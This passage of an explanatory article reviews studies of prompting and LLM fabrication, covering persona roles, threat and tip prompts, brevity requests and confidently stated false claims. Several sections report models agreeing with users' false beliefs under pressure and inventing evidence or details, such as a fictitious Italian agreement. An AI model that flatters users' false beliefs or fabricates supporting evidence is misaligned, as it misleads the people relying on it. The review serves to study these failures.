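Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, came closer to testing this. They took real requests in which users had assigned a role and ran each one on eight models, with and without the role. A simulated user then asked follow-up questions. Another model scored the responses from 1 to 5 for avoiding statistics, studies, links, quotations and other details that nothing in the conversation supported.

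| Score for avoiding unsupported details (higher is better) | No role | With role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.88 | 4.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.78 | 4.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.72 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.80 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.78 | 4.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.73 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.70 | 4.62 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.63 | 4.51 |

The differences are small, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better with a role. The overall decline disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for response length, which suggests that roles add unsupported details mainly by making models elaborate. When the largest Qwen model's responses failed this check, about a third of the problems were unsupported statistics and about a quarter were named people, organisations or other entities.

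These scores don't measure fabrication directly, because the grader didn't look anything up. It could mark down a true statistic that lacked a source. Human graders also agreed with it only moderately on this measure, so Ji and colleagues treat the result as an indication of the direction of the effect rather than its size.

Roles had a much larger effect on whether the models followed other instructions. The share of responses that obeyed every rule about things like word count, format and required phrases fell by 17 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 78% to 58%. The study didn't test instructions to abstain, but a user who combines an expert role with "write 'not sure' if you are unsure" can't assume that the model will still follow that instruction.

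### Tips and threats

In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on a podcast that "models tend to do better if you threaten them." The Wharton group tested this claim later that year, as Search Engine Journal describes in *Researchers Test If Sergey Brin’s Threat Prompts Improve AI Accuracy*. In some prompts, the group threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR. In others, it offered the model $1,000 or a trillion dollars, or said that the answer was important to the user's career.

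The researchers used the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, and asked each one 25 times per prompt. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Threats and offers of tips had no overall effect on accuracy. On individual questions, however, accuracy rose by as much as 36% or fell by as much as 35%, and the researchers could not predict which.

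Such swings can easily convince people that a trick works. Suppose a model gets a hard question right 20% of the time and 1,000 people ask it. About 800 get a wrong answer. If those 800 ask again with a threat that has no effect, about 160 will get the right answer, and some will tell others about it. Asking again without the threat would have worked just as often. People rarely threaten a model that has just answered correctly, so they rarely see a right answer turn wrong after a threat.

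Even when a model answers a question 25 times with each prompt, luck can produce large differences. If the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly with either of two prompts, then in about one in 130 comparisons the first prompt will get at least nine more right answers than the second, a gain of 36 percentage points. The Wharton study made thousands of comparisons, so luck may explain many of the largest differences it found. Some prompts may help with some questions, but a user can't tell from one success.

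Rudeness is also said to improve answers. Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* describes a 2025 study in which ChatGPT answered 84.8% of very rude prompts correctly, four percentage points more than for very polite ones. The study spread 250 prompts across several levels of politeness, so it is weak evidence that insulting a chatbot helps. Like the Wharton tests, it measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether threats or insults affect invented details in longer answers.

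### Requests for short answers

Asking for a brief answer can increase fabrication if the question contains a false assumption. Giskard, a company that sells AI testing tools, found this in a test of 17 models. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes questions based on satirical news stories, such as which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins an election. One model invented a confidential agreement called "Colère" under which Italy would send its Carabinieri.

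Some prompts asked for a brief answer or one only a few words long, while others set no limit. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly more likely to present the satire as fact. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided this error 84% of the time with ordinary instructions but only 64% of the time when asked to be brief, the largest drop in the test. GPT-4o fell from 74% to 63%.

Dora (2025) explains in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that rejecting a false assumption usually takes more words than accepting it. "Italy" answers the question about elite units in one word, but correcting its false assumption takes at least a sentence.

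When the question is sound, a shorter answer tends to contain fewer errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at different lengths. Their fact-checking software found support for 94.5% of the claims in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biographies contain nearly nine times as many unsupported claims.

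The longer biographies were less accurate mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably. To check whether early mistakes were causing later ones, the researchers put a false detail, such as a wrong birth date, into the first sentence and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% of claims supported, against 90.8%). Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. A user who asks for 500 words on an obscure person is therefore likely to get more invented detail than one who asks for 100.

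*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from a word limit, which raised the accuracy of four larger open models by 26 percentage points. But Hakim tested the limit on only 115 of 1,485 problems, all ones that large models had answered less accurately than small models. The result therefore doesn't show how a word limit affects answers to ordinary questions. The problems covered maths, science and reading, and did not test for invented facts.

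A user who wants a short answer can reduce the risk by allowing an exception, for example "Answer in one sentence, but tell me if the question is based on a mistake." None of these studies tested that wording, but it allows the model to point out a mistake in the question.

### False claims stated with confidence

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested how models respond when a user states a false or controversial claim with more or less confidence. A hesitant user asked "Could it be true that…", while a very confident one wrote "I firmly believe that…" or cited a clever teacher. Confidence made 10 of the 17 models significantly less likely to reject the claim, by as much as 15%. Different models were vulnerable to confidence and to brevity:

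| What significantly weakened the model's resistance to false claims | Models |
|---|---|
| Both brevity and confidence | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) |
| Brevity only | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Confidence only | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3 (original version) |
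| Neither | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

Newer models have replaced most of these. Giskard's follow-up, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), covered GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found little or no improvement in resisting hallucination over models from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that the user stated outright, but no better when a question assumed something false. The follow-up reports no new comparison of short and ordinary answers, and later tests of that effect are hard to find.

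The effect of confidence has held up better. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models available in December 2025 on about 13,000 claims. For each claim they wrote five prompts, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting it. The table gives the share of false claims that each model rejected, averaged over the five prompts:

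| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% |

Reasoning helped every model, but all of them agreed with false claims more as the prompts became more insistent. Even with reasoning switched on, models failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of the false claims in the most insistent prompts. Those prompts also demanded an article instead of asking a question, so the user's confidence isn't the only possible cause.

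Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always after the user asked for an article or report. Steven Schwartz made similar requests to ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*.

A model's training also affects how readily it agrees with users' false beliefs. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed with false beliefs more often. The researchers changed the models themselves, so asking an ordinary chatbot to be friendly may not have the same effect.

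Users can avoid some of this pressure by asking "Is it true that…?" before they ask for an article, a summary of the evidence or a list of supporting sources. The neutral question lets the model answer no, whereas a request for supporting evidence implies that some exists.
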